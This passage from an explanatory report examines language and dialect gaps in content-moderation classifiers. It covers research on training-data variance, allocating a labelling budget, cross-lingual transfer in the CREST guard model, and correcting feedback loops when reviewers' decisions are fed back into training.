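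Chen and colleagues found both patterns in real data. Their model used US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and it missed high earners more often among women than among men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut that gap by 40%, but they estimated that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points. Some of the remaining gap seems to be due to noise. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, perhaps because the census categories describe men's management jobs better. In a test on book reviews, by contrast, they estimated that collecting more examples for authors of the under-represented gender might eliminate the gap.

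The language gap in moderation probably involves more variance, and less noise, than the gap in lending. A thin credit file doesn't contain the missing information, whatever model the lender uses. A threat in Kiswahili usually contains what a native speaker needs to recognize it, so a classifier with enough examples could learn to recognize it too. But friends and enemies can both use the words in the comment by the man in Nairobi, so more training examples won't settle that case, though a reviewer who can see the rest of the conversation might.

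### Which language gets the next labels

Labelling money is limited too. An obvious rule is to spend it on whichever language the classifier handles worst. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, show that this can waste much of the budget. (Cai also led the lending study discussed earlier, and four of the seven researchers on this one worked at Meta.)

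Their example is a model that detects deforestation in satellite images of four countries. The budget is 1,000. Labelling an image costs 2 in country 3 and 1 elsewhere. Performance is the square root of the effective number of examples, and an image from another country counts as 0.3 of an example. In country 2, a local image counts as only 0.5.

| How the budget is spent | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average |
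| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same number of images from each country | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Always on the worst-performing country | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| To maximize the average | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

Under the third plan, the budget buys 500 images from country 1, 500 from country 4 and none from the others. Country 2 still does better than it would with equal numbers of images from each country, because the budget buys more images in total. Country 3 does worse, and the gap between the best and worst countries grows from under 3 points to over 8. Maximizing the average can therefore leave out a language whose labels are expensive, such as one with few trained annotators.

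Cai and colleagues let the model's developer give extra weight to chosen groups. They warn against penalizing inequality directly, because with a strong enough penalty, scores of 1, 1 and 1 would rank above scores of 2, 3 and 4. Maximizing the sum of the scores' logarithms avoids this problem. It favours groups with low scores, but any improvement still raises the total.

A developer rarely knows in advance how much new examples will help. The paper's method uses the budget in small batches, giving each batch to the group where it should add most to the weighted total. It estimates this from how much the latest batches helped. The researchers prove that the method is optimal if each extra example helps less than the last and the gain from one group's data doesn't depend on how much data the other groups have. The method also came close to the best result in simulations where the second condition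 didn't hold.

They then simulated a genetic test for disease risk, with separate models for people of European and African descent. They designed the simulation so that the test worked less well for Europeans and improved more slowly for them as training data was added. Increasing the training data from 500 to 5,000 people raised the test's value per person by 0.29 for Europeans and 0.62 for Africans. Under a rule of always helping the worse-served group, all the new training data went to the European model, where the last examples added almost nothing.

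For moderation, this means a platform should consider how much the next 1,000 labels would improve the classifier in each language, as well as how poorly it performs there now. The improvement is hardest to measure in small languages, where a detection rate may have a margin of error of 10 points, which is too wide to reveal a gain of 3 points.

When labels help, the savings can cover their cost quickly. In the earlier example, a better Kiswahili score saved 20 units of cost per 1,000 posts, before counting the cost of improving the score. If the improvement took 10,000 labels at 1 unit each, it would break even after 500,000 posts. Twitter had more than twice that many German tweets in a day.

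### Training in 13 languages to cover 100

Like the satellite example, CREST, a classifier by Bansal and Mishra, relies on data from one group helping another. They translated a set of harmful requests into 100 languages and ran them through XLM-R, a model already trained on text in those languages. They then grouped the languages into eight clusters by how similarly XLM-R represented them. From each cluster, they picked one or two languages with plenty of data (13 in all, including Swahili) and trained the classifier on machine translations of about 30,000 English examples.

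On six safety benchmarks, the larger version of CREST had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and just under 85 across 11 low-resource languages it hadn't been trained on. The lowest score was 82.6, in Icelandic, and Hausa scored 83.9. Most guard models showed a much larger gap in the tests of African languages described earlier, though the tests weren't the same.

The averages overstate accuracy because three of the benchmarks contain only harmful requests, and a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. JBB-Behaviors has equal numbers of harmful requests and similar harmless ones, so flagging everything would score 67. On that benchmark, CREST scored 78 in English, 71 in Hausa and 69 in Thai.

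Bansal and Mishra also compared this transfer between languages with direct training. In Assamese, a classifier trained on Assamese examples scored 84.7 and one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained classifier did slightly better than the Sindhi-trained one. Across 15 languages in the same cluster, classifiers trained on Hindi averaged 85.6 and those trained on Sindhi averaged 78.0. A developer with a small budget would therefore get more from Hindi examples, even for speakers of some other languages.

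But the Assamese and Sindhi examples were translations of the same English ones, so they contained no local slurs or threats, and the comparison doesn't show what examples written by native speakers would add. The test items were mostly translations too. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a dataset with cultural norms from different regions, the larger CREST scored only 56.8, compared with 76.6 for DuoGuard, a guard model that supports 29 languages. Transfer seems to be an easy way to extend general knowledge of harm to more languages, but local knowledge has to come from another source.

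### Sending reviewers' decisions back into training

Re-evaluation can supply that local part. Each time a native speaker judges a Kiswahili post, the platform gets both a decision and a real training example. Targeted re-evaluation therefore produces the most new labels in the languages with the fewest existing ones. But a platform that reviews one group's posts more closely will also record more violations in that group, and may wrongly conclude that the group is more harmful.

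Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this loop in software that assigns police patrols. In their simplest model, one officer visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area equals its share of the crimes recorded so far, and the officer records only crimes found on these visits. If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. Visits there add slightly more crimes to the record, which leads to more visits, while the first area adds none when nobody is there. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the split of visits depends on the starting records and on chance, and still doesn't settle at half and half.

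The researchers also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. A fair division between the two areas with the most recorded crime would have sent police to one of them 57% of the time, but the model ended up sending police there every time.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the officer goes. In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, if reports and discoveries count equally, the first area gets 46.4% of the visits by the paper's formula, instead of the correct 47.6%. The error is larger when the crime rates differ more. This calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. User reports on a platform are less reliable, since organized groups can inflate them and people may stop reporting if nothing happens.

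Ensign and colleagues adjust crime records for how likely police are to visit each area. If police go to one area 90% of the time and the other 10%, the system discards 90% of the crimes they discover in the first area and 10% of those in the second. Dividing each area's count by the chance of a visit has the same effect without discarding any records. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program, the correction brought the predictions close to the true division of crime between the areas on average, though they still varied a lot from run to run.

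The same correction works for posts. In this example, two dialects have the same number of harmful posts, but reviewers check nine times as many posts in the first dialect.

| | First dialect | Second dialect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful posts | 100 | 100 |
| Posts reviewed at random | 4,500 | 500 |
| Harmful posts found | 45 | 5 |
| Harmful posts found ÷ share reviewed | 100 | 100 |

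A system that learned from the raw counts, or treated every unreviewed post as harmless, would wrongly learn that the first dialect was nine times as harmful. Keeping the reviewers' "harmless" decisions also helps, since 1% of the reviewed posts in each dialect are harmful. But when a platform chooses posts by their scores, the chance of review varies, so the platform has to record it for each post. Posts with no chance of review can't be represented at all, which is another reason to review some posts at random.

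The correction removes the systematic error but not the uncertainty. With only five harmful posts found in the second dialect, the true number there could plausibly be from about 10 to 190.

Dividing by the share of posts reviewed also can't correct wrong labels. If the reviewers miss 10% of harmful posts and wrongly remove 5% of harmless ones, they will record about 263 violations in the first dialect and 29 in the second. Dividing by the share reviewed gives about 585 in each, nearly six times the true number. If the reviewers don't know the first dialect and wrongly remove 20% of its harmless posts, its corrected figure rises above 2,000. A classifier trained on those decisions will learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of harm, as may have happened with Meta's classifier for Palestinian Arabic. Before using such decisions for training, a platform should have people who know the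 dialect check a sample of them, including posts that the first reviewer left up.
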